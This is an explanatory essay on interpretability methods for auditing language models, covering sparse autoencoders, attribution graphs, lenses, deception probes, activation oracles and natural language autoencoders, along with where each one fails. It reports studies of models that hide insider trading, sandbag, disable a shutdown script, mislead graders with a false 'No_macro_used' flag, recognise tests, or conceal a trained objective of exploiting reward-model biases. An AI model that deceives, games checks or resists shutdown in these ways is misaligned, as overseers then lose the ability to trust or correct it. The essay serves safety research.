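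Steering gives evidence about whether a feature affects the model's behaviour, while a list of texts that activate the feature does not. A feature can activate on flattery, yet steering with it may not change what the model does, so an auditor who finds such a feature still has to check its effects. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* of May 2026, Goel, Kauvar and Turner report that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether steering with it will change the model's behaviour.

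### What a reconstruction leaves out

The usual score for an autoencoder is the fraction of variance unexplained, so a score of 0.1 means the autoencoder explains 90% of the variance.

An invented example shows how little that can mean for an audit. Suppose the activations of the assistant that goes easy on veterans' business plans vary along four independent directions.

| What the direction tracks | Variance | Does the tool rebuild it? |
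|---|---|---|
| Topic of the plan | 60 | Yes |
| Tone of the conversation | 30 | Yes |
| Layout of the reply | 9.5 | No |
| Going easy on a veteran | 0.5 | No |

The tool explains 90%. An improved version that also rebuilds the layout would explain 99.5% but would still contain nothing about veterans.

The last direction has a low variance because it is rarely active, although its signal is strong when it is. It takes the value 10 when the user is a veteran and 0 otherwise, and one conversation in 200 involves a veteran, so its variance is 0.005 × 0.995 × 10², or about 0.5. The topic direction typically varies by √60, or about 7.7, so when the assistant is being soft with a veteran, the softness direction moves more than the topic direction does.

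Training has the same bias. If we ignore the penalty, giving the veteran signal a place in the dictionary would reduce the average squared error by about 0.5. Giving a place to a pattern that appears in one conversation in ten, at a strength of only 4, would reduce it by 1.6. If the dictionary has room for only one of them, it will learn the more common pattern. Templeton and colleagues found gaps of this kind. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the 34-million-feature dictionary had features for only about 60% of them.

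Researchers can instead measure how much the missing part affects the model's predictions. They replace the activations with the reconstructions, let the model continue, and measure how well it still predicts text. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tested GPT-4 this way, using a dictionary of 16 million features. With the reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. This measure is better than variance because it weights a direction by its effect on the output. But it is still an average over ordinary text, so a disposition that appears once in 200 conversations hardly affects it.

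Chris Olah, a founder of the field, has suggested that much of a network might be "effectively unobservable dark matter" (quoted in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*). *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Riggs and Tegmark, 2024) studied the error, the part of a network's activations that sparse autoencoders fail to reconstruct. A linear formula applied to the original activation predicted about half of this error and more than 90% of the variation in its size, so the error is not just noise. Larger autoencoders mostly had high error on the same passages as smaller ones.

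Engels and colleagues then compared the part of the error that the formula predicted with the part it did not. The unpredicted part contained fewer features that an autoencoder had yet to learn, but it caused a proportional share of the damage to the model's predictions. So a bigger autoencoder should recover some of the error, but some of it may not be a sum of sparse features. An auditor can't assume that this last part is unimportant, since the model's performance depends on it.

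A team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 trying to improve scores like these. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) express some regret about that work. They write that a perfect reconstruction would have been wonderful, but they never knew how to interpret one that was only better than the last, or what level of error would be good enough.

### Explaining one answer at a time

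A dictionary lists features without showing how the model uses them to reach an answer. Anthropic's attribution graphs are an attempt to show this for a single prompt. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied them to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. They trained a substitute for the model's neurons, made of 30 million features, to reproduce the output of each layer's neurons rather than copy an activation, as a dictionary does. Features in the substitute have additive effects on later ones, so the researchers could calculate how much each active feature contributed to each later feature and to the answer. Separate nodes in the graph represent whatever the substitute failed to reproduce.

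In one test, the researchers prompted the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph showed features for Texas active between "Dallas" and the answer, "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model's answer changed to "Sacramento", which is good evidence that it used the state as an intermediate step.

Lindsey and colleagues reported that the graphs gave them what they judged to be satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they chose to try. This figure doesn't measure how much of the model's computation the graphs explain, or what share of users' prompts they would work on. Even in the successful cases, the graphs capture only part of the mechanism. They take as given which parts of the earlier text the model drew on, so they can't show why it drew on those parts. When the work came out, Anthropic reported that a person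 needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words. In the veterans example, such a graph might well connect "military service" to "encourage", but an auditor would see this only if they had already picked a veteran's conversation to examine.

Some newer tools list concepts without explaining the mechanism. Anthropic's Jacobian lens starts from a table of how much each number in the output would change if each number in a middle layer changed slightly. Averaging these tables over many positions in many texts gives one linear map per layer, which turns an activation into a list of related words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, noticed that some positions contribute mostly noise. Their version sorts activations into clusters, gives each cluster its own table, and in practice mostly discards the clusters that produce poor results. In their tests,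 it recovered the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably than the original. An auditor can use it without labels, but it can show her only concepts that correspond to a word or piece of a word.

### Probes

If the auditor knows what she is looking for, she can use a much simpler tool called a linear probe, which multiplies each number in an activation by a weight and adds up the results. Astral Codex Ten explains it with a network of three neurons whose average activation on texts about cats is [0.8, 0, 0.35]. With those numbers as the weights, a new activation of [0.7, 0.1, 0.4] scores 0.70 and one of [0.1, 0.9, 0] scores 0.08, so a threshold between the two scores would classify only the first text as being about cats. In practice, researchers fit the weights to labelled examples of texts that are about the subject and texts that aren't.

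In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) tried this on dishonesty in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. One of their two training sets consisted of simple factual statements, which the model processed under instructions to be either honest or deceptive. They then tested the probes on quite different material, including cases in which the model concealed insider trading from its manager or deliberately did badly on a test of dangerous abilities. A deceptive response had a 96% to 99.9% chance of scoring higher than an honest one, depending on the test set. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary conversations, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses.

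Those figures are high for a probe with such simple training, but Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues considered them too low for a robust defence. Arithmetic supports that judgement. If one response in 10,000 is deceptive, a million responses contain 100 deceptive ones. The probe would flag at least 95 of these and about 10,000 honest responses, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct. The 95% also covers only deceptions that the researchers had set up and could recognize.

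Simple probes have also outperformed sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) compared the two methods. The hardest test used prompts unlike the training examples, including jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect even there. The best single autoencoder feature couldn't separate harmful from harmless requests even among the training examples. A combination of about 20 features did well on the training examples and similar ones, but distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts.

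The team also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstructions instead of the original activations, and this probe also did worse on unfamiliar prompts. The autoencoder had lost some of the information about harmful intent. This is the same kind of loss as in the invented table, but it occurred in a real model and affected a property that a safety team cares about.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) made a broader comparison, using 113 datasets and difficult conditions such as few examples, mislabelled examples and a shift between training and test data. Autoencoder features sometimes beat other methods on a single dataset, but adding them to a researcher's existing methods brought no consistent improvement. Nanda, Engels and colleagues had predicted the opposite. They reasonably expected that a classifier built from a few meaningful features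 would be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data.

How well probes work in unfamiliar settings seems to depend on the property they detect. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on artificial conversations to recognize high-stakes ones. On real conversations, the probes did about as well as medium-sized language models that read the text, using around a millionth of the computation. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) had more trouble preparing probes for Google's live products. Probes that detected requests for help with cyberattacks in short inputs did badly on long ones. Changing how a probe combines its readings across a long text helped, but the researchers also had to train on more varied data before the probes worked broadly.

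Lies are harder to detect. *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) contains 72,863 lies and honest answers from four open models, with variation in why the model lied and what it lied about. The detection methods tested on it, some of which used the models' internals, consistently missed certain kinds of lie, especially those that nobody could identify from the transcript alone. Those are the lies for which an auditor most needs access to the internals. High stakes and requests for hacking tools are visible in the text, so a probe for them mainly saves money.

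A probe also can't find a property that nobody has labelled. To build one for softness towards veterans, the auditor would need soft and frank reviews of comparable plans, sorted by someone who already suspected the difference. By then she would have found the behaviour, and the probe would only help her monitor it. Even if she trained a probe for every fault she knew about, they could all give reassuring readings on an assistant with a fault she hadn't thought of.

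### Two laboratories change course

Results like these persuaded Google DeepMind's team to turn from reverse-engineering whole networks to problems that bear more directly on safety, a change Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in December 2025. They measure progress with "proxy tasks", tests with objective answers that stand in for the real goal, and they first try the methods that take the least effort. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with the team's leader, Neel Nanda, says that Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the programme is probably dead and sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

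In the post itself, the team is more careful. They accept that fuller reverse-engineering might succeed with more time and investment, and they don't dismiss sparse autoencoders, which have revealed things nobody was looking for, such as a model's internal signals for whether it can recall facts about a person or place. They conclude that autoencoders are good for discovery, but that a researcher with a specific question is better off building a dataset for it.

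When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognizing tests. Researchers subtracted a steering direction for test recognition, and the rate rose to about 8%. A simple direction worked at least as well as features from an autoencoder. In another case, Nanda and colleagues investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down. They read its chain of thought, guessed that conflicting instructions had confused it, and stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority. The model then complied every time, so they did not need to examine its internals.

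Critics of the new approach think it will select the wrong research. A commenter on the post argued that nobody can say in advance how a fundamental breakthrough will be useful, and that researchers who insist on knowing will not make a breakthrough. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that research on internals now has to compete with easier methods that use only a model's text, so it survives by outperforming them, whether or not it produces any understanding. Nanda and colleagues concede part of this. They disagree among themselves about how much undirected research the field needs. They would keep some, but expect curiosity to attract enough researchers to it without encouragement.

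The critics' objection is reasonable for auditing, because a proxy task needs a known answer. A method that is good at finding unknown dispositions will therefore get credit only for the known ones it finds. Exercises with a deliberately planted behaviour partly avoid this problem, and the DeepMind team supports them for that reason.

Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change over the following year, for different reasons. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to aim mainly at decomposing networks completely into interpretable parts, and now favours work that should help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. DeepMind's team wanted fewer elaborate white-box methods because simple methods, including black-box ones such as reading what a model writes, are often enough. Anthropic's team wants usable white-box methods soon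 because the black-box ones may stop working. Lindsey writes that reading what models write is becoming less reliable, as newer models solve harder problems without spelling out their reasoning, and that recent misconduct by AI systems has created a demand for investigations into what the model was "thinking".

The two teams have decided that complete decoding will not arrive soon enough to rely on, but neither change shows that networks can't be decoded. Anthropic still studies how models think at several levels of detail, and its *Circuits Updates* of June 2026 included a new kind of sparse autoencoder by Der, Kamath and Thompson.

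### The argument that neurons were legible all along

In October 2026, between those two announcements, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had gone in the wrong direction years earlier. He had helped establish the case for superposition, but now thinks that he and others misread the evidence. In his view, most neurons have one main function, and researchers can study them directly without building a dictionary first.

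Cammarata starts with the neuron for cats' faces and car fronts, which he now thinks detects a V shape. The evidence for this goes beyond the two examples the explanation was invented to fit. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, as the explanation predicts, and that rounded shapes push it the other way. Cammarata also retrained the image model the neuron came from, making ordinary improvements to its architecture but keeping its size and training data the same. He had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original model's last layer, but in the retrained versions 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

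When a neuron still seems to respond to several unrelated things, he usually finds what he calls recursive generalization, in which the neuron comes to respond to related things as training goes on. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi highlights another of his cases, a neuron in a large language model that responded to "pr", to strings of encoded web addresses and to some Bengali. The addresses contained "pr" words once decoded, and so did the Bengali once translated.

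Cammarata's main figures for language models come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. He counts a neuron's positive and negative values as two "poles", and estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, his project at OpenAI found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

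thezvi, who thinks the work good and important, warns that the rise from 1.7% to 90% doesn't compare like with like. The two figures come from different models and different definitions. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a fairer comparison, in which Cammarata returned to GPT-2 XL, the model behind the 1.7%, and judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. Chance in drawing the sample could shift that by about four percentage points either way, so the sample is large enough. The definition is the weak spot. "One main meaning" is easier to satisfy than the 2023 test, and nobody knows what the old network would score if the old test were run with the new tools.

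Cammarata acknowledges that the share depends on what counts as one thing and on how many of a neuron's weaker responses an auditor includes, since weaker responses tend to bring in more loosely related material. When he looked only at strong responses, in small samples, he put the share of neurons that weren't arbitrary mixtures closer to 97%. Nanda thinks the definition is too loose. According to IBTimes UK, he called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and said that several of its examples still look to him like neurons with more than one meaning.

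Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, superposition may still occur elsewhere. Each layer of Qwen3-32B has 25,600 neurons, and all of them write into the same list of 5,120 numbers, so the patterns they write can't all be at right angles to one another. Most probes and many autoencoders read the lists passed between layers, so they still have to deal with overlapping patterns.

The more serious objection for an auditor is that neurons may do something in combination that they don't do alone. Nanda accepts that it may be possible to make sense of some of what a neuron does, but doubts that anyone could guarantee a complete picture. In his example, reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects could form part of a plan to take over the world whenever it is active together with a neuron for socks. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, which make 1.3 trillion pairs and even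 more groups of three. The 2% to 4% of poles that Cammarata doesn't yet understand would also number between 65,000 and 130,000.

Cammarata expects a network's size to make it easier to decode. Each neuron that researchers understand limits what its neighbours could be doing, much as each answer in a crossword limits the next, and larger models have narrower neurons that are easier to recognize. He therefore thinks mapping a whole network may be easier than searching it for something as vague as "deception", which is probably made up of many smaller parts that nobody has named. He also suggests that such a map might be most of what the field needs, though he calls this highly speculative. If the assistant's softness towards veterans comes from thousands of small adjustments, mapping every neuron at least gives auditors somewhere to look for them, which a probe or a single feature does not.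 Auditors would still have to work out that thousands of correctly labelled neurons, each harmless on its own, together cost veterans money.

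## Turning activations into sentences

Neurons, features and probes give the auditor labeled numbers, and she has to work out what they mean together. Other tools turn an activation into words, and the newest produce whole paragraphs. These tools are much easier to use, but a fluent paragraph can be convincing even when it describes the activation incorrectly.

### Lenses and oracles

The logit lens is the simplest of these tools. A model scores the possible next tokens by multiplying its final list of numbers by a fixed matrix. The logit lens applies the same matrix to a list from an earlier layer, as if the layers in between did nothing. This produces a ranking of tokens that the auditor can read.

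Skipping the later layers does little harm near the end of the network, where each layer changes the list only slightly. Earlier layers represent concepts along different directions from the ones the final matrix reads, so the ranking there is often meaningless. The Jacobian lens corrects for this by replacing the skipped layers with their average effect. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) found that the two lenses agree closely in the last several layers, and that the Jacobian lens also gives readable results at depths where the logit lens does not.

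Both lenses produce lists of single tokens, which can't express how concepts relate. If "veteran" and "gentle" both ranked highly while the assistant reviewed a plan, the auditor wouldn't know whether the assistant was being gentle because the user was a veteran.

An activation oracle can answer that kind of question in a sentence. It is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and *Activation Oracles* (2025) aims for one that can answer any question about them. The oracle starts as a copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains a question in plain English and placeholder tokens, where researchers insert the activations. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), the standard training consists of conversations about activations, yes-or-no classification tasks, and predicting the text just before or after the activations.

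Researchers can then ask about things the model never wrote down. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking an oracle whether a model believes it is being evaluated or deployed. The researchers ask twice, swapping the order of the options, because an oracle may be biased toward the last one.

Oracles make things up, and the question itself can prompt them to. They can also reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that, as any reader of the transcript could. *Building Better Activation Oracles* treats this as a problem for evaluation, since an oracle may answer correctly without finding anything beyond what is in the transcript. Oracles can also answer "no" wrongly. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation represents from what an oracle can put into words, and describes blind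 spots for particular concepts.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

An oracle needs training questions with known answers, and it answers only the questions the auditor thinks to ask. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, May 2026) describes a method without those limits, which uses three copies of the model.

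The first copy is the target, whose weights stay fixed. The researchers run text through it, record an activation from one layer, and scale it to length one to get *h*. The second copy, the verbalizer, receives *h* in place of one token in a prompt that asks for a description, and it writes a few short paragraphs. The third, the reconstructor, reads only those paragraphs and produces *ĥ*, a guess at *h*. It uses the model's layers up to the one that *h* came from, plus a final linear step. The combined error of the verbalizer and reconstructor is |*h* − *ĥ*|².

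A plain copy of the model was not trained to read an activation in place of a token, so it writes nonsense when given one. The researchers therefore began by giving Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text and asking it to list the features a language model would use to predict what comes next. They then trained the verbalizer to write such a list from the activation at the end of the snippet, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the list. After this stage alone, the reconstructions usually explained 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations.

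The rest of the training used reinforcement learning. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, the reconstructor converts each one back into an activation, and training makes the descriptions with the smallest errors more likely. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns to reduce its error on the same descriptions. A penalty limits how far the verbalizer drifts from its original style. By the end of training, the autoencoders in the paper explained 60% to 80% of the variance.

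The method takes a lot of compute. The verbalizer generates about 500 tokens per activation, so explaining a 1,000-token conversation produces half a million tokens for a single layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to explain every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, so auditors have to choose which parts of a long transcript to examine.

### Why a good score doesn't require a true description

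Apart from the penalty on drift, training rewards only accurate reconstruction. In early experiments without the imitation stage, some runs produced garbled text while their reconstruction scores kept rising. The verbalizer was evidently encoding information in a form that the reconstructor could use but people could not read.

Readable text can mislead in a similar way. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "a retired colonel asks about his bakery" whenever the review assistant was lenient with a veteran. The reconstructor would learn which activation goes with that sentence, and would rebuild it accurately even if the user was a former navy cook planning a launderette. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues more generally that accurate reconstruction shows that a text contains enough information to identify an activation, but the text may still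 describe it wrongly.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites evidence of this gap from a similar system that Chalnev built independently. The system's explanations could be used to pick the right activation out of 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes still classified the same activations better.

The score can also fail to reward true information. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, show that for activations of length one, the lowest average error any reconstructor can reach from a text *z* is

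2 − 2|*μ*(*z*)|

where *μ*(*z*) is the average of all the activations that could have led to that text. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. With no description the average is zero and the error is 2. A text that narrows the choice to north or east brings the error down to about 0.59. A text that narrows it to east or west is just as informative, but east and west cancel, so the error stays at 2 and the verbalizer gains nothing by writing it.

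Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their objective doesn't force the text to be readable or related to the activation's contents, so they tested for both. To look for a hidden code, they paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points or translated them into French before giving them to the reconstructor. The scores fell only slightly, so the ordinary meaning of the words must carry most of the information. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) uses a further safeguard, scoring explanations with an independent reconstructor as well as the one that learned alongside the verbalizer.

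They then checked whether the meaning was informative, using five tests where they could predict what an activation should contain. For example, an explanation should reveal a user's occupation if the conversation implied it. Scores rose during reinforcement learning for all three models they studied, Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Some gains were small, such as the Opus 4.6 explanations' rise from 83% to 86% on a set of classification questions, so most of that ability was already present after the imitation stage.

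The Opus 4.6 autoencoder had the lowest reconstruction scores of the three but did best on four of the five tests. The training runs differed in too many ways for a fair comparison, but an auditor can't use reconstruction scores to rank explanations of different models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also note that a language model given the original text would probably do well on all five tests. The tests therefore show that explanations contain real information, but not that they reveal anything a reader of the transcript would miss.

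### How often explanations invent details

Explanations often contain false statements about the text the model was reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Haiku 4.5 extract checkable claims from the Opus 4.6 explanations and compare them with the text. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports an accuracy of about 64% for general themes and 24% for specific details such as quotations and numbers. The false claims tend to be close to the truth. One explanation, for a passage about Korean historical records, correctly identified the subject but named a source the passage didn't mention.

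Lek and colleagues found higher error rates in the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. Depending on the model, 76% to 93% of the claims in the autoencoders' explanations were unsupported or contradicted by the source text. In one case, the source gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly described the text as being about someone's real name, but offered the wrong names "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell".

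The same explanations were still informative enough for another model, reading nothing else, to pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. Invented details can help, because even a wrong name of the right kind narrows down what comes next.

More training doesn't seem to fix the problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. They propose rewarding the verbalizer for conveying the whole range of activations that fit a description, rather than one best guess. This slowed the increase in unsupported claims.

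These error rates don't measure how often an auditor would be misled about a model's intentions. A claim is "unsupported" if the source text neither states nor implies it. If a model privately suspected it was being tested, a correct report of that suspicion could count as unsupported because the text doesn't mention it. Nobody can check such a report against the text, so a false one would also go undetected.

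Fraser-Taliente and colleagues offer two rules of thumb. Themes are more reliable than details, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the explanations of neighbouring tokens. They established both rules using claims about the text, so an auditor has to assume that the rules also hold for claims about what the model was thinking. Recurrence also doesn't rule out a systematic error by the verbalizer, since that would recur too.

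### Checking explanations against other evidence

Because of these errors, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat an explanation as a hypothesis and test it by other means. Their most convincing case concerns an early version of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation it replied in Russian to a distressed user who mentioned vodka. The explanations referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. In five such conversations, each with a different language, the explanations mentioned that language well before the model used it.

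The early references suggested that the model had learned to look for a user's "real" native language. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. The explanations had led them to a fact they could verify without trusting the explanations.

In another case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. Its explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that. An attribution graph of the answer supported this account.

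The explanations also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues inferred that the model had noticed the mismatch and had not planned to deceive anyone. Gurnee and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens to a similar case, and the word "hiding" appeared before the model's tool call had returned anything. They attribute this to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private. Auditors could therefore mistake a word that only reflects the instructions for evidence of a motive.

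The researchers can also edit an explanation and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the explanations of its activations at the end of that line mentioned "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse throughout the explanation, converted both versions into activations, and steered the model with the difference. The model stopped using "rabbit" as the rhyme and mostly ended the line with "mouse" or "house", but the steering worked only about half the time and some of the lines were odd.

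A second edit was more directly about values. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered the model with the resulting difference in activations, odd answers increased more than they did with a random direction. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so it probably changed how the model represented the reward instead of just promoting a word. But the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

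A more troubling incident in a training run of Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, prompted the study of that toy case. The task prohibited macros, but the model used one and added a variable named "No_macro_used", set to true. Explanations of its activations described the variable as a trick to mislead whoever graded the work, although its written output contained no such reasoning. Anyone who reads the code can see that the label is false, so the explanations add only the motive.

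### Suspicions that the model didn't state

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Auditors usually learn that a model suspects a test only when it writes so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their autoencoder to look for suspicion that Opus 4.6 never expressed. In one test, the model learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. In one run, the model declined to blackmail him and never mentioned a test, but one of the autoencoder's explanations contained the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

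To measure how common this was, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and generated an explanation for each token. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if a grading model found awareness of a test in any of the 50 explanations. By this measure, more than 5% of transcripts showed awareness on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model never said it suspected a test. Stated awareness exceeded 5% only on the blackmail evaluation.

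| Type of transcript | Share with awareness in the explanations |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| A test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Anthropic staff using Claude for coding | 4% (2 of 50) |
| Ordinary use of Claude.ai | under 1% |

The first, second and fourth figures come from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers. All are shares of transcripts, and they could be inflated because a transcript counts if any one of its 50 explanations is flagged. If the grader wrongly flagged one explanation in 1,000, it would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts. The low rate in ordinary use suggests that such mistakes are much rarer, at least on ordinary conversations. The researchers treat the 4% from staff coding as a rough noise floor, but that is two of 50 transcripts, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere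 from about 0.5% to 14%, so evaluation rates just above 5% are weak evidence.

The method can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, it found less awareness than the model openly stated. If the relevant passage makes up 1% of a response several thousand tokens long, a sample of fifty tokens will miss it about 60% of the time. Explanations of tokens right next to a stated suspicion also often showed no sign of it.

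Nobody can check these figures against what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the figures changed when the situation seemed more or less like a test. Steering the model towards or away from recognising a test moved measured awareness in the expected direction on all six evaluations they tried. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic lowered measured awareness or left it unchanged on all eleven they tried, though several differences were within noise. They conclude that the measure tracks awareness but isn't calibrated, so 26% on one benchmark and 16% on another are more useful for comparison than for estimating how often the model suspects a test.

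The suspicion of being tested could still come from the verbalizer. It is itself a language model, and it may have learned that stories about an engineer, an affair and an imminent shutdown are usually tests. If the activation encodes the story, the verbalizer could add the suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that this could happen in principle, but think it less likely than if they questioned the model afterwards, because the verbalizer receives one activation rather than the whole conversation. The steering results show that the verbalizer responds to a signal for being tested, but not whether it also reports suspicion without that signal.

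"Awareness" also means different things in different tests. On SWE-bench Verified, some explanations included the benchmark's name, but a model can recognise a familiar type of coding problem without behaving differently. In a blackmail test, a model's suspicion that it is being tested could affect the choice that the test measures.

### Finding a planted motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether explanations help an auditor find a hidden objective, using the one that human teams had looked for in Anthropic's earlier exercise. Synthetic documents about a made-up research paper had taught a version of Haiku 3.5 that the reward models used to grade AI systems share 52 biases, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so.

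The auditor was an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. To succeed, it had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting the biases of reward models, which is harder than listing the model's odd habits. Agents with the autoencoder but no training data succeeded in 12% to 15% of runs, compared with under 3% for agents without the autoencoder, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent asked the model for a recipe, got one that included chocolate, and found "known reward model biases" or a similar phrase in the autoencoder's explanations. A sparse autoencoder had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the motive behind them.

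The 12% to 15% success rate comes from attempts to find one objective in one model. If runs were independent, ten attempts at 12% would give a 72% chance of at least one success. In a real audit, however, nobody would know which of the ten reports was right.

The test was also easier than a real audit in one respect, because an auditor looking for an unknown motive would not know which layer to use. The researchers trained the autoencoder on a layer near the middle of the network, where earlier work had found the relevant concept. The output of an autoencoder trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the network often mentioned individual biases but not reward models.

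Explanations didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents found. They also didn't help agents that could search only the pretraining text, which contained the synthetic documents, because a search for "reward model" found those documents almost immediately. Explanations did help agents that could search all the training data. These agents mostly searched the data from later training, which didn't contain the documents, so the autoencoder could provide information that their searches had missed.

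The researchers trained the autoencoder on general text that didn't include the synthetic documents. But the verbalizer began as a copy of the altered model, so its weights contained what that model had learned. When it wrote about reward models, it may have drawn on this knowledge as well as on the activation. Either source can help an auditor find the motive, but an auditor who wants to know whether the motive was active in a particular conversation needs to tell the two apart.

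### What the model can put into words

All these tools depend on some of the model's internal state being expressible in language. Gurnee and colleagues, also at Anthropic, investigated how much of it is. The Jacobian lens assigns each token in the vocabulary a direction that, on average, makes the model more likely to say that token now or later. The researchers define the "J-space" as the activations one can build by adding a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. It contains what the model is in a position to say, even if the model never says it.

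The researchers first tested whether this part of the activation controls what the model reports. When they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it, the lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. When they replaced the "Soccer" direction with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". They then built representations of many concepts without using the lens, and split each into the part inside the J-space and the rest. The part inside held only 6% to 7% of the variance, but swapping it brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the rest.

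The same small part carries much of the model's unstated reasoning. When asked how many legs a web-spinning animal has, the model answers 8 without writing "spider", and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced it with "ant", the answer changed to 6. In 90 questions that required an unstated step like this, swapping the part inside the J-space changed the answer as predicted 61% of the time. Swapping the rest did so 28% of the time, and 6% when the researchers prevented the swap from affecting the J-space.

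For whole activations, the J-space accounted for at most 10% of the variance beyond what random directions would explain. A small share of the variance determined most of the answers, so this figure doesn't measure how much of the computation or of the model's values words can cover. Most of the clearest sparse autoencoder features outside the J-space concern grammar and bookkeeping, which matter little to an auditor of values.

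A good reconstruction score doesn't guarantee that a description captures the model's reasoning. If the J-space holds no more than 10% of the variance in the models that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied, a description could explain 70% of the variance and still leave out everything the model was using to reason.

Some of what lies outside the J-space affects behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked, the model gave French as the passage's language and Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. When asked to continue the passage, though, it still produced fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" was in the J-space in every case, but continuing the text didn't depend on it.

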